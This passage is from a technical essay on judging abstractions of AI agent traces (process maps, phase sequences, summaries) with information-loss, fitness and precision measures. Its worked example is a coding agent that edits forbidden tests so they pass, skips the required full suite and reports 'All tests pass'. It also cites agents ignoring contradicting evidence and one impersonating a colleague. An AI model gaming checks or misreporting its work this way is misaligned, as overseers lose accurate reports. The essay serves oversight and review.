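# Measuring how faithful and readable an abstracted agent trace is

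## Agent traces and what it means to abstract one

An AI agent is a large language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a search engine. The model makes a call, receives the result and makes the next call, until it stops and reports to the user. Software around the model records these steps, and the record of a session lasting several hours can have hundreds or thousands of entries. Few people read all of it. Most read something shorter, such as a diagram of the process, a sequence of labelled phases, or a few sentences by the agent or another model describing the work.

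The shorter version is an abstraction of the record. It may leave out the one action that a reviewer needed to see, and it may contain a statement that nothing in the record supports. Both faults can be measured. Some of the measures predate AI agents and come from process mining, which reconstructs how companies actually work from the data that their software stores. Its practitioners also had to turn overly detailed records into readable steps.

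### Events, traces and logs

An event is one recorded action of the agent, such as a tool call with its arguments and result. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) sets out the notation of process mining, in which an event is a tuple e = (c, a, t, d₁, …, dₘ). Here c identifies the event's case, a names the activity, t is the time, and d₁, …, dₘ hold whatever else the system stored. For a coding agent, c would be the session, a something like "edit file", and d₁, …, dₘ the file path, the new text and the editor's reply. A trace σ = ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩ consists of exactly the events of one case, in order. A log is a multiset of traces, so the same sequence can occur more than once. The underlying log is the full machine-recorded trace, or set of traces, against which one checks an abstraction.

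In an invented example session, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads structured text. The user forbids changes to the tests and requires the agent to run the full test suite before finishing. The trace has twelve events, which the last column groups into phases.

| Event | Recorded action | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read issue | Locate |
| 2 | Search code | Locate |
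| 3 | Read parser | Locate |
| 4 | Edit parser | Patch |
| 5 | Run parser tests: fail | Validate |
| 6 | Read parser tests | Locate |
| 7 | Edit parser | Patch |
| 8 | Run parser tests: fail | Validate |
| 9 | Edit parser tests | Patch |
| 10 | Run parser tests: pass | Validate |
| 11 | View diff | Finish |
| 12 | Commit | Finish |

The agent's closing report reads: "Fixed the parser bug. All tests pass. Committed."

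A deviation is an action or omission that departs from the agent's instructions. This session has two. In event 9, the agent edits the tests, which the user had forbidden, and the parser tests pass only after that edit. The agent also never runs the full test suite, which the user had required. It runs only the parser tests, in events 5, 8 and 10. A reviewer can see the edit in event 9, but can find the omission only by checking the whole trace against the user's instruction.

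Work on coding agents also counts missing actions as departures. *From Plan to Action* (2026) compares agents' traces with the plan in their instructions. An agent that explores the code, patches it and submits without reproducing the bug or validating the fix scores 0.5 for phase compliance. The final answer is a poor guide to whether an agent skipped steps like these. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, opens with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs gave the same correct answer, but their traces differed.

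### Abstraction as a function

*Event abstraction in process mining* (van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues, 2020), a review of 21 articles, gives the standard account of abstraction. Its example is an office that handles compensation claims for concert tickets. When a clerk registers a request, the software writes three events, reg_act_start, opsi_pp_open and reg_act_end. Each means little to a manager on its own, so an abstraction technique replaces all three with the coarser event they make up, "register request".

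Formally, the technique is a function α that maps a sequence of fine events σ to a sequence of coarser ones, α(σ) = σ′. Normally |α(σ)| ≤ |σ|, and the aim is a much shorter sequence. An algorithm that draws a process model from raw click data tends to produce a tangle that no one can interpret, but grouping the data first can produce a diagram that a person can follow. Van Zelst and colleagues also warn against the simpler alternative of keeping only the most frequent events, which yields models that fit the data badly. This would be even worse for reviewing an agent, because it would remove the forbidden edit, which happened only once.

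The phase column above is such a function. It turns twelve events into nine steps: Locate (1–3), Patch, Validate, Locate, Patch, Validate, Patch, Validate, Finish (11–12). The reduction is modest because the session is short and the agent keeps switching phases. Longer sessions contain long stretches of one phase, so they shrink more.

All 21 methods assign a fine event to a single coarse event. Each coarse event therefore corresponds to a definite set of fine events, which a reader who doubts it can check. The phase version has this property, but the closing report does not. "Fixed the parser bug" presumably covers events 4 and 7, and arguably event 9, but a reader can't tell from the sentence exactly which events it covers.

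In 13 of the 21 methods, one kind of fine event can, at least in principle, belong to several coarse activities. Agent traces need this flexibility because an agent may run a test before any edit to help find a bug, then run the same command after an edit to check the fix. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), a tool that draws coding agents' traces as coloured graphs, one node has two colours because the agent issued the same command both while localizing a bug and while validating its patch.

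So α depends on context, and somebody has to choose the rules. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, had two human annotators and a language model label each type of action, and then wrote rules for the ambiguous ones. Under those rules, an edit to a test file after a patch counts as validation, so event 9 would be labeled Validate instead of Patch, as it is in the table. Both labels are defensible, but a reader couldn't learn from either one that the agent rewrote the tests.

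### Map, labelled steps, summary

α need not return a sequence. In the wider sense an abstraction is any shorter representation made from the underlying log, and three products are common enough to need judging.

A process map is a graph or formal model of which activities can follow which. The simplest kind has one node for each activity and an arrow from a to b wherever b comes directly after a in some trace. If we ignore whether the tests passed, the map of the parser session has nine nodes and ten arrows, and the arrow from "edit parser" to "run parser tests" represents two occurrences. The map keeps the node "edit parser tests" but loses the order in which the agent went through its loops, so a reader of the map alone cannot tell whether the agent edited the tests before or after its second edit to the parser. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact graphs of this kind from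 agents' traces in milliseconds and uses them to predict the next step and failure. It also recommends them for safety auditing, though success at prediction is no evidence that a human auditor would spot a deviation in such a graph.

A labelled step sequence keeps the order of the steps but drops their detail. Liu and colleagues write a trace as a string of the letters L, P and V, for localization, patching and validation, with a subscript for the length of each run. One agent's repair of a bug in the Django web framework is L₅P₅LPV, thirteen actions in five phases. Another agent fixed the same bug with L₆P, which shows that it did no validation. They use the strings to check whether agents followed a prescribed order of phases, allowing returns to earlier ones. The parser session would pass that check under either labelling of event 9, because it contains all three phases in the right order.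 But the three letters can't record which file the agent edited or which tests it ran, so they can't show whether it met the user's two conditions. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 symbols and separates passed test runs from failed ones, which would show that events 5 and 8 failed and event 10 passed.

A written summary is prose, either the agent's own closing report or an account by a second model that reads the log afterwards. Of the three, it is the easiest to read and the least closely tied to the events. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of 90 core studies, sorts the products of log analysis by their "distance from recorded evidence". Segments, annotations and layered summaries stay fairly close to the record. A reconstruction of the reasoning behind an agent's actions is further from it, because the agent never emitted that reasoning. The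 survey also finds that staying close to the record does not make the results stable, since a different model or annotator can give the same trace different boundaries and labels.

### How process mining reached agent logs

The *Process Mining Manifesto*, which van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues wrote for an IEEE task force, requires only that events be in order and that each refer to an activity and a case. Analysts use such data to discover a model of the process, check recorded behaviour against a model (conformance checking), or add information such as waiting times to a model. An agent's trace meets these requirements with almost no changes, because the session is the case, each tool call is an activity, and the software already timestamps each call.

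Two groups made the connection in 2025. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth studied an agent that uses three tools to answer questions about semiconductor supply chains. They asked it 69 questions ten times each, turned the 690 trajectories into an event log and looked for patterns they could correct by changing the agent's instructions. Their procedure includes an optional step that merges detailed events into higher-level patterns, which is abstraction in van Zelst's sense.

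Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a small team of agents 290 times on the same calculation, 1 + 2 − 3 ∗ 4/5. One agent, the project manager, had instructions to delegate and never to call the arithmetic tools itself, but the resulting map showed that it called them in most runs. This abstraction made the deviation easy to see because the workshop version of the paper labelled each activity with both the agent's name and the tool's name. With the tool's name alone, the manager's additions and the calculator's additions would have shared a node, and the map would not have shown the deviation. The workshop version treated each run as a trace, whereas an earlier version treated each agent as one, so there is more than one way to define a trace. The session is the sensible unit for reviewing what an agent did with a user's request.

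Later work dealt with events that are harder to name than tool calls. In a conversation with a customer-service agent, each event is free text, and the same request for confirmation can be worded in many ways. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all the sessions, write a shared vocabulary of activities and label every turn from it. The mapping from turns to activities is therefore a model's output and can contain the model's errors.

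The manifesto compares discovered models to geographic maps. A hiking map and a road map of the same region differ, and it makes no sense to ask which one is perfect. The same applies to abstracted agent traces. An abstracted trace that helps a developer cut wasted steps may be useless to a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent touched the tests, so anyone judging an abstraction has to state its purpose.

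### The world, the log and the abstraction

An abstraction can differ from the log, and the log can differ from what happened. Van der Aalst and colleagues say that logs should be trustworthy, meaning that every recorded event really happened, and complete within their scope. They grade logs on five levels. At the middle level, the recorded events match reality, but some events may be missing.

Agent logs also have gaps. Wang and colleagues compared 16 approaches to logging and found that most record inputs, outputs and operational data, while fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Most record from inside the agent's own software, and only a few record from outside, at the level of the network or the operating system. If a logged command starts a second program, even a detailed log may include the command and its printed output but nothing about the files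 the second program changed.

The parser session's log is complete and accurate by stipulation, so the absence of an event for the full test suite proves that the suite was never run. If the log were incomplete, the same absence would prove only that no run was recorded. Even an abstraction that agrees with the log can be wrong about what happened. If the test program had silently skipped half of the parser tests in event 10 and printed "pass", the log, the label Validate and the closing report would all agree, and all would be misleading.

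The sentence "All tests pass" shows the opposite case, a claim that goes beyond the log but may still be true. The log shows that the parser tests passed after the agent altered them, but it contains no evidence about the rest of the suite, which might well pass if someone ran it. A reviewer would have to run the tests to find out whether the claim is true.

Measures of an abstraction compare it with the log, so any error or gap in the log affects them too. They cover four things. The first is what a reader could learn from the log but can no longer learn from the abstraction. The second is whether what remains is true to the log. For a process map, this means fitness and precision, which are roughly whether the map allows the behaviour that occurred and whether it excludes behaviour that never did. For a written summary, it means checking for omitted actions and unsupported claims. The third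 is how long the abstraction takes to read. The fourth is whether a reviewer who has read it notices problems, such as the agent editing the tests and never running the full suite.

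## Information loss: what can no longer be told from the abstraction

In the phase version of the parser session, the word Patch stands twice for an edit to the parser and once for the forbidden edit to the tests. If the agent had obeyed and edited the parser all three times, the phase version would have had the same nine steps, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the agent edited the tests. Information is lost in this way whenever several different logs map to one abstraction, because a reader can no longer recover the differences between them.

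Information theory has a measure of the loss that accounts for how likely each log is. Counting the logs that share an abstraction is a poor measure, because some of them are much more likely than others.

### Conditional entropy

Entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone gains on learning which of several possibilities is the case. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The conditional entropy of the log given the abstraction is what a reader who already has the abstraction would still gain, on average, from seeing the log:

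H(log | abstraction) = −Σₓ P(x) · log₂ P(x | α(x))

Here x ranges over the possible logs, P(x) is the probability of x, and P(x | α(x)) is the probability of x given its abstraction α(x). The result is zero if every abstraction corresponds to exactly one log.

If α is a fixed rule, the same quantity equals the difference in Shannon entropy, H(log) − H(abstraction). *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) defines information loss as this difference and proves that it is never negative, since a deterministic process cannot create information. According to *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011), it is the only measure of loss, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. Losses from successive steps must add up, the loss from a random choice between two maps must be the weighted average of their losses, and the loss must vary continuously with the probabilities.

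Being able to add losses is useful because people often abstract a log in stages, first naming the events, then merging them into phases, then writing a paragraph about the phases. For a chain of deterministic systems, *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013) likewise proves that the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. No stage has a negative loss, so no later stage can restore what an earlier one dropped. If the phase sequence omits the name of the edited file, a language model that summarizes only that sequence cannot recover it. But a language model may word the same log differently each time, so part of the entropy of its summaries comes from the model. The conditional entropy of the log given the summary still measures the loss in that case, but the log's entropy minus the summary's entropy no longer does.

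If each Patch step is equally likely to edit a source file or a test file, independently of the other steps, then three steps allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and the phase version loses 3 bits by omitting which kind of file each step edited. It also loses other details, including whether the tests passed and what the agent searched for.

Agents mostly edit source files, however. If a test edit has probability 0.05, the expected loss is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits per step and 0.86 bits for all three steps. Learning that a particular step was a test edit would give the reader −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits, fifteen times the average. The average is low because 19 times out of 20 the reader would learn only that the agent had edited source code, as expected. If test edits occur once in a thousand steps, the expected loss falls to about 0.01 bits per step, but learning that a particular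 step was a test edit would give the reader almost 10 bits.

Average loss therefore undervalues rare events, and deviations are often rare. An abstraction that hides every deviation can look almost lossless, especially when agents seldom deviate. Anyone who uses the measure for review should also compute −log₂ P(x | α(x)) separately for the sessions that contain a deviation. For the parser session, this loss is about 4.5 bits on the question of which files the agent edited, compared with an expected loss of 0.86 bits.

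The probabilities usually come from a collection of past sessions. If a team has 64 equally likely sessions with 64 different logs, the logs have 6 bits of entropy. If the phase version sorts them into 16 groups of four, the abstractions have 4 bits, so the loss is 2 bits. But long agent traces seldom repeat, and in a small collection their phase sequences may all differ too. The estimated loss is then zero, although nobody could identify the forbidden edit from any of the sequences. Replacing each log with a number from 1 to 64 would also give a loss of zero. The formula assumes a reader who knows every possible log and can look up which ones match, which no human reviewer can do.

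### What a directly-follows graph keeps

A directly-follows graph is the simplest process map. It has an arrow from a to b wherever b comes directly after a, and it usually also marks where traces start and end and how often each arrow occurred. For the parser session, such a graph with counts leaves open only whether the test edit came before or after the second parser edit. If both orders are equally likely, the loss is one bit. Without the counts, infinitely many traces fit, because the agent could have gone round either loop any number of times.

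Process miners mostly draw these graphs from many traces to learn what the underlying process allows. For a large class of processes, the graph loses none of this information. These processes consist of nested blocks, in which activities run in sequence, as alternatives, in parallel or in a loop, and no activity appears in more than one place. The log must also contain every direct succession that the process permits. Each kind of block then produces its own pattern of arrows. For example, alternatives have no arrows between them, while parallel activities have arrows in both directions. With some further restrictions, mainly on loops and optional steps, an algorithm can identify the blocks from the arrows and rebuild the exact process from a finite log.

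Where the arrows are ambiguous, two richer graphs can help. One, the minimum self-distance graph, has an arrow from a to b if b occurs between two occurrences of a that are as close together as any other two. It distinguishes loops from parallel work, and it also shows the order of steps in the parser session, which was an open question. Between the two parser edits, the agent ran the tests and read them. In the other possible order, the test edit would also have come between the parser edits, adding an arrow from "edit parser" to "edit parser tests".

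The concurrent-optional-or graph also shows which activities can be absent and how the presence of one depends on the presence of another. Suppose an agent must check the code's style and update the change notes, in either order. If some sessions do only one of the two, the plain graph without counts has the same arrows as if every session had done both. The concurrent-optional-or graph distinguishes these cases, which matters to a reviewer because skipping either task is a deviation.

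All these guarantees concern what the process as a whole allows, so they don't establish what happened in one session. They also depend on each activity having a single place in the process, a condition agents break whenever they reuse a command for a second purpose.

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent asks for permission to deploy some software, writes the answer to a file ("log"), and then deploys or stops. In one pair of sessions, it behaves correctly:

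{approved-log-deploy, refused-log-stop}

In another pair, it does the reverse:

{approved-log-stop, refused-log-deploy}

Both pairs give the same directly-follows graph with the same counts. Arrows run from "approved" and "refused" to "log", and from "log" to "deploy" and "stop". Only the reversed pair contains a violation, a deployment after a refusal. The graph records which activity came immediately before another, and every path passes through "log", so it doesn't show which answer came before which outcome. The minimum self-distance graph doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because no activity repeats within a session.

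More data does not solve this problem. With 100 approvals, 100 refusals, 100 deployments and 100 stops, the graph is consistent with any number of violations from 0 to 100. Counts help only when the number of approvals differs from the number of deployments. If 100 sessions contain 95 approvals and 97 deployments, at least two deployments followed a refusal. Splitting "log" into "log approval" and "log refusal" would remove the problem, so the loss depends on both the labels and the type of graph.

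### Loss relative to a question

The directly-follows graph of the deployment sessions shows exactly how many deployments there were but gives no information about whether a refusal preceded them. It is therefore more useful to measure loss relative to a stated question. Let q be a function that takes a log and returns the answer to that question. The loss relative to q is H(q(log) | abstraction), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the abstraction. This loss can never exceed the total loss, and it can be zero even when the total loss is very large. For example, the line "test files edited: 1; full test runs: 0" omits nearly all of the parser session but is enough to answer both questions that the user's conditions raise.

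| Question about the parser session | Phase sequence | Directly-follows graph with counts | Closing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent edit the tests? | Unknown | Yes, once | Unknown |
| Did it run the full suite? | Unknown | No | Apparently yes, though the log shows no run |
| Did it edit the tests after its second parser edit? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did it go back to locating the bug after a test run? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

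Entropy relative to a question is still an average, so a rare "yes" still adds little to it. But the definition also gives a test that needs no probabilities. An abstraction loses nothing about a question if the answer is the same for every log that shares the abstraction. It fails if even two such logs have different answers, as in the two pairs of deployment sessions. The closing report's "apparently yes" has a separate fault, because it may leave a reader certain of the wrong answer. Entropy doesn't measure what readers come to believe, only how much uncertainty the true probabilities leave.

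Agent developers already measure information loss relative to one question, what the agent will do next. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, the surrounding software replaces the older history with something shorter. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for doing this, aims to compress the trace while leaving the distribution of the agent's future decisions approximately unchanged. It describes the compressed trace as an approximation to a sufficient statistic, which is a reduction of data that loses nothing relevant to a given question.

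*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) starts the same agent twice from the same state, once with the raw history and once with the summary, and counts the immediate failures and repeated work that the summary adds. The run with the raw history is a control, because agents make mistakes with their full history too. A follow-up, *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026), argues that only such a paired comparison, not success at the whole task, can show whether a particular compression did harm.

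A reviewer needs different information from the agent. After event 10 of the parser session, the agent needs to know that the tests pass and that it still has to view the diff and commit. A summary that omits event 9 could leave the agent's next actions unchanged and so pass the paired test, but a reviewer who relied on it would miss the violation.

### How far a reader's decision shifts

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how compression affects a judgement. A language model compressed 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large American companies. It reduced each document to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each read either the source or the compressed text and gave the probabilities of a bearish,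 neutral or bullish verdict on the company. The researchers averaged three readings of every text.

They compared the verdicts in two ways. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the most probable verdict changes after compression. Total variation distance also registers shifts too small to change the verdict:

d(p_c, p_s) = ½ Σᵥ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|

Here p_s(v) and p_c(v) are the probabilities of verdict v after reading the source and the compressed text. If a reviewer of an agent's session thinks a deviation is 90% likely after reading the log and 60% likely after reading the abstraction, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the verdict stays the same. If the reviewer thinks it is only 30% likely after reading the abstraction, the distance is 0.6 and the verdict changes.

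A model can give different verdicts on the same text, so the readers also read the uncompressed source again. Their verdict changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. After ordinary one-pass compression, it changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls, and the mean distance roughly tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153 for filings and from 0.041 to 0.128 for calls. When the researchers varied the budget from 5 to 40 bullet points on a subset of 150 documents, larger budgets reduced the distance, but verdicts still changed much more often than on rereading.

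The summaries were fluent and factually plausible, so checking each statement for truth would not have exposed the problem. Much of the problem was in which facts the summaries kept. Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and sorted them into headlines, boilerplate and context, where context means the caveats and comparisons that a reader needs to interpret a headline. Context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% in the compressed version. They then put omitted facts back into the summaries that had flipped a verdict. Restoring context brought back the original verdict in 37% of the flipped filings, whereas restoring the same number of boilerplate or random facts did so in 16–19%. For the calls, the gap was narrower, at 33% against 19–27%. Telling the compressor to keep the qualifiers with each point cut the flip rate for filings to 21.2%.

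Agent traces have the same structure. "Parser tests pass" is a headline, and "after the agent edited them" is the context that changes its meaning. The design would carry over to traces, with the log as the source, the abstraction as the compressed text, and "complied" or "deviated" as the verdict, ideally given separately for each of the user's instructions.

Some of the financial study's method would have to change for agent logs, though. The study treats the verdict from the full source as the standard, but that verdict may be wrong. It is even less reliable for a log of thousands of events, where a reader may miss a deviation even with the full log. It would be better to plant deviations, so that the right answer is known in advance. Flips from "deviated" to "complied" also need a separate rate, computed over only the sessions that contain a deviation. If 5% of sessions contain one and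 an abstraction hides them all, a reader who judges perfectly from the logs will change the verdict in only 5% of sessions, fewer than the readers in the financial study changed just by rereading. The readers should also be people. Lee and colleagues used only models and name this as a limitation.

### Exact replay and readable description

One way to avoid information loss is to keep the whole log and prove that it is accurate. Liu (2026) did this in *Auditability Is Not One Property* for small neural networks that learn control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. A verifier restarts the simulated environment from the recorded starting point, repeats each recorded action and checks that the resulting state and reward match the record exactly. If every step matches, the recorded actions produce the recorded results in that environment. The check does not show that the original recorder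 was honest or why the network acted as it did.

A trace can keep all its information and still be unreadable. A compressed file, for example, has zero loss in terms of entropy, but a reviewer who opens it learns nothing. The full trace of one training run of the pole-balancing network has about 97,600 steps, too many for anyone to inspect. A lossless compression scheme for the traces explained nothing about them and saved no more space than ordinary file compression.

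Readable descriptions need evidence of their own, because two behaviours can share much of a description and still differ. Liu also condensed each network's behaviour into rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". On average, two separately trained networks shared 56% of their combined rules. Yet in fresh situations they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which is about chance with two possible actions. These are toy tasks whose environments repeat exactly. An agent that browses live websites or sends payments has no such environment to restart, so exact replay is often unavailable for the sessions a reviewer would most want to check.

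Software can keep the log and the description side by side. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) proposes this for the text an agent sees of its own history. The software shows each recorded field unchanged, summarizes it, replaces it with a pointer to the stored original, or omits it, and keeps the full trajectory available. If it cannot confirm that a pointer leads to the right object, it has to show the field unchanged. The same arrangement would let a reviewer drill down from an abstract step to the events it stands for. The system as a whole then loses nothing, but the reviewer has to know which steps to open, and the label Patch does not distinguish the third Patch step from the first.

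### Which events an abstraction has to keep

Nobody can keep everything in view, so the remaining problem is choosing what to keep. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what matters. The study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and checked whether anything in the trace had contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Something had in 68 runs (72%), but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

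The 41 unmentioned cases matter most for abstraction. In all of them, a summary based on what the agents wrote about their work would lack the evidence, which remains only in the raw tool results and messages. Abstractions tend to cut these first because they are long. An abstraction can also lose an error because of where it occurs in the run. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and a median of 67% of the run's length then passed before the symptom appeared. An abstraction that condenses the beginning and gives the end in detail will often show the failure without its origin.

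How often a kind of event occurs doesn't show how much it matters, either. In one of the study's example traces, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the log's 201 events, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and they explain the whole failure. If the trace were abstracted into phases, it would consist mostly of waiting.

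These figures call for caution. A language model did the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with human annotators. They did compare where the model placed the start of each error with human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. They excluded seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because they were too long to read in one pass, but such traces need abstraction most. They also studied only failed runs. Successful runs may contain many observations that seem to contradict the agent's beliefs, and keeping all of them would then make the abstraction long. Contradictions are also much easier to recognize once one knows which belief was wrong.

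Some details that may matter later can be recognized without hindsight. An abstraction can keep every action that changes something outside the agent, every failed check together with what the agent did next, and every result that conflicts with a later claim. It also has to keep the instructions, because without them readers can't tell which events deviated from them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a system for finding the critical error in long traces, uses a model to compress each step to three different lengths. Its prompt requires the model to keep prohibitions, preconditions and plans at all three lengths, and to drop the surrounding prose first.

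For the parser session, these rules would keep events 8, 9 and 10 next to the user's two conditions. A reader would see the tests fail, the agent edit the tests, and the tests pass. The agent never ran the full suite, so there is no event to keep for that. To show the omission, the abstraction has to list each required action with the number of times it occurred, including zero.

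## Fitness and precision of a process map

A process map represents every sequence of activities that follows its arrows from start to end. Fitness and precision both compare these sequences with the recorded traces.

Process miners usually judge a map on its fitness, precision, generalization and simplicity. *Event Stream-Based Process Discovery using Abstract Representations* (van Zelst, van Dongen and van der Aalst, 2017) defines fitness as the fraction of the behaviour in the log that the map also describes, and precision as the fraction of the behaviour in the map that the log also contains. Generalization is how well the map covers behaviour that is not in the log, and simplicity is how complex the map is or seems.

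A map can have perfect fitness and still be useless. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) points out that a very simple map can fit perfectly and give no insight. At the other extreme, a map that just lists the recorded traces has perfect fitness and precision but is no more useful to the reader than the log.

### Token replay

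The older of the two common ways to measure fitness is token replay. It needs the map in the form of a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and activities move them. An activity can occur only when every place leading into it holds a token. It consumes those tokens and produces one in each place that follows. A program replays the trace one event at a time, and if an event occurs when its token is absent, the program adds the missing token and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens consumed (c), produced (p), missing (m) and remaining (r):

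fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

Suppose the map allows only edit-test-commit and the agent's trace is edit-test-edit-commit. The second edit needs a token in the starting place, which is empty by then, so the program supplies one. The token this edit produces is never consumed. One of the five consumed tokens was missing and one of the five produced tokens remains, so the fitness is 0.8.

The problem with counting tokens is that the count depends on how the map is drawn. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (Tax, 2019), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a trace that stops one step before the end of a three-step map and has a fitness of 2/3. Adding an invisible routing step to the map raises the fitness to 3/4, even though the map still allows exactly the same traces. Adding more invisible steps can bring the fitness of the same unfinished trace arbitrarily close to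 1.

Comparing the map's arrows with arrows drawn from the log, without replaying the traces, can understate fitness. Syring and colleagues tested a measure of this kind, which compares two tables of which activities follow which. Two traces that their example map fully allows scored only 0.72, because 10 of the 36 cells differed. The map also allowed some activities in orders that the two traces didn't show, which is a matter of precision and should not lower fitness.

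### Alignments

Alignments avoid the problem with invisible steps. An alignment pairs the trace with one complete path through the map, using three kinds of move:

- In a synchronous move, the trace and the path both take the same step. This costs 0.
- In a log move, the trace contains an event that the path does not. This normally costs 1.
- In a model move, the path contains a step that the trace does not. This also normally costs 1, or 0 if the step is an invisible one.

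A program then searches for the cheapest alignment. For the example, it is this one, where ≫ marks the absence of a step:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | edit | test | edit | commit |
| Map | edit | test | ≫ | commit |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To turn the cost into a score between 0 and 1, one divides it by the worst-case cost, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment) / (worst-case cost)

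In the worst case, every event in the trace is a log move and the shortest path through the map consists entirely of model moves. Here that is 4 + 3 = 7 moves, so the fitness is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

The trace scores a fairly high 0.86, even though its unmatched event is an edit that the agent never tested before committing. The trace edit-edit-test-commit gets the same score because it also has one extra edit, although its test came after both edits. The score depends on how many steps fail to match, regardless of how much harm they could do.

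The costs are adjustable, but raising the cost of an unmatched edit has a limited effect on fitness because it also raises the worst-case cost, in which both edits are log moves. If an unmatched edit costs w and everything else costs 1, the fitness is 1 − w/(2w + 5). This is 0.6 when w = 10, and it never falls below 0.5, however large w becomes. The two orders of events would also still have equal scores, because the weight applies to the activity "edit" wherever it occurs.

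The list of moves is more useful to a reviewer than the score, but it can be ambiguous. If the map also lets the agent return from testing to editing any number of times, edit-test-edit-commit has two optimal alignments, each with one mismatched move. One treats the second edit as surplus. The other accepts that edit and adds the missing test as a model move, which is the explanation a reviewer would want. Both alignments give the same score, but a program that returns only one may return the unhelpful one.

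### One mismatch among a thousand events

On the map with the loop, the same error lowers fitness less in a longer session. If the agent edits and tests many times, then makes one last edit and commits it without testing, the best alignment still has one mismatched move, but the worst case for a trace of n events has n + 3. The fitness is 0.93 for 12 events, 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000, although the untested commit is just as serious in all three.

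Pooling sessions dilutes a deviation in the same way. The fitness of a whole log is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty of its optimal alignments to the total worst-case penalty. If 99 sessions follow edit-test-commit exactly and one is edit-test-edit-commit, the log's fitness is 1 − 1/601, or 0.998.

With pooling, adding a bad session can raise the fitness. For example, a log of two sessions, one that matches edit-test-commit and one made of three activities that aren't in the map, has a fitness of 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. Adding edit-test-edit-commit, which the map also forbids, raises the fitness to 1 − 7/19 = 0.63, because the new session fits the map better than the average. Tax uses a log with the same costs to show that alignment-based fitness violates a property one might demand of any such measure, namely that adding traces the map forbids must lower the score.

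The simplest alternative is the share of traces that fit completely. In the same example, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the third session is added. Of the three fitness measures Tax examines, only this one meets all nine properties he lists. He still uses alignments in the rest of the thesis, because the simple share treats a trace that almost fits the same as one that has nothing to do with the map. That choice is sensible for judging how well a map represents messy data, but I think the simple share is better for finding deviations. At the least, I think any report of an alignment score should include the number of sessions that contain an unmatched step.

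### Precision and the flower map

Most precision measures go through each recorded trace step by step and compare the activities that the map allows next with the activities that the log contains at that point. An allowed activity that never occurs there is an escaping edge. Measures compare steps because a single loop lets the map allow infinitely many different traces, which makes the share of them found in the log zero or undefined.

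The standard test case is the flower map, which allows all its activities in any order, any number of times. Its name comes from its shape, a single centre with one loop per activity. Given the session edit-test-commit, a flower map over these three activities has a fitness of 1, as it would for any other sequence of them. Before each event, though, it allows three activities and the log contains one:

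precision = ⅓ (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3

If stopping counts as a fourth option at every point, the precision is 1/4. Either way, the flower map alone shows that the agent did nothing other than edit, test and commit, but not whether it tested before it committed.

The directly-follows map of the parser session allows the whole trace, so its fitness is 1. Nine of the twelve events were the only option at their point in the map. The other three came after a run of the parser tests, where the map allows the agent to read the tests, edit the tests or view the diff. The map's average precision over the twelve events is therefore (9 × 1 + 3 × 1/3)/12, or 0.83, compared with 1/9 for a flower map over the same nine activities.

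Papers differ in how they take the average. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* averages the ratios, as above. *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (Tax, Lu and colleagues, 2017), in its worked example of escaping edges, divides the total number of recorded options by the total number of allowed ones. For the parser session, that gives 12/18, or 0.67, from the same map and log.

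The escaping edges are easier to interpret than either number. They show that the map, if its arrows have no counts, also allows a session in which the agent edits the parser, tests it once, views the diff and commits, without editing the tests. Low precision means that the map allows many such alternative histories, which is another form of the information loss described in the previous section.

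### Objections to the precision measures

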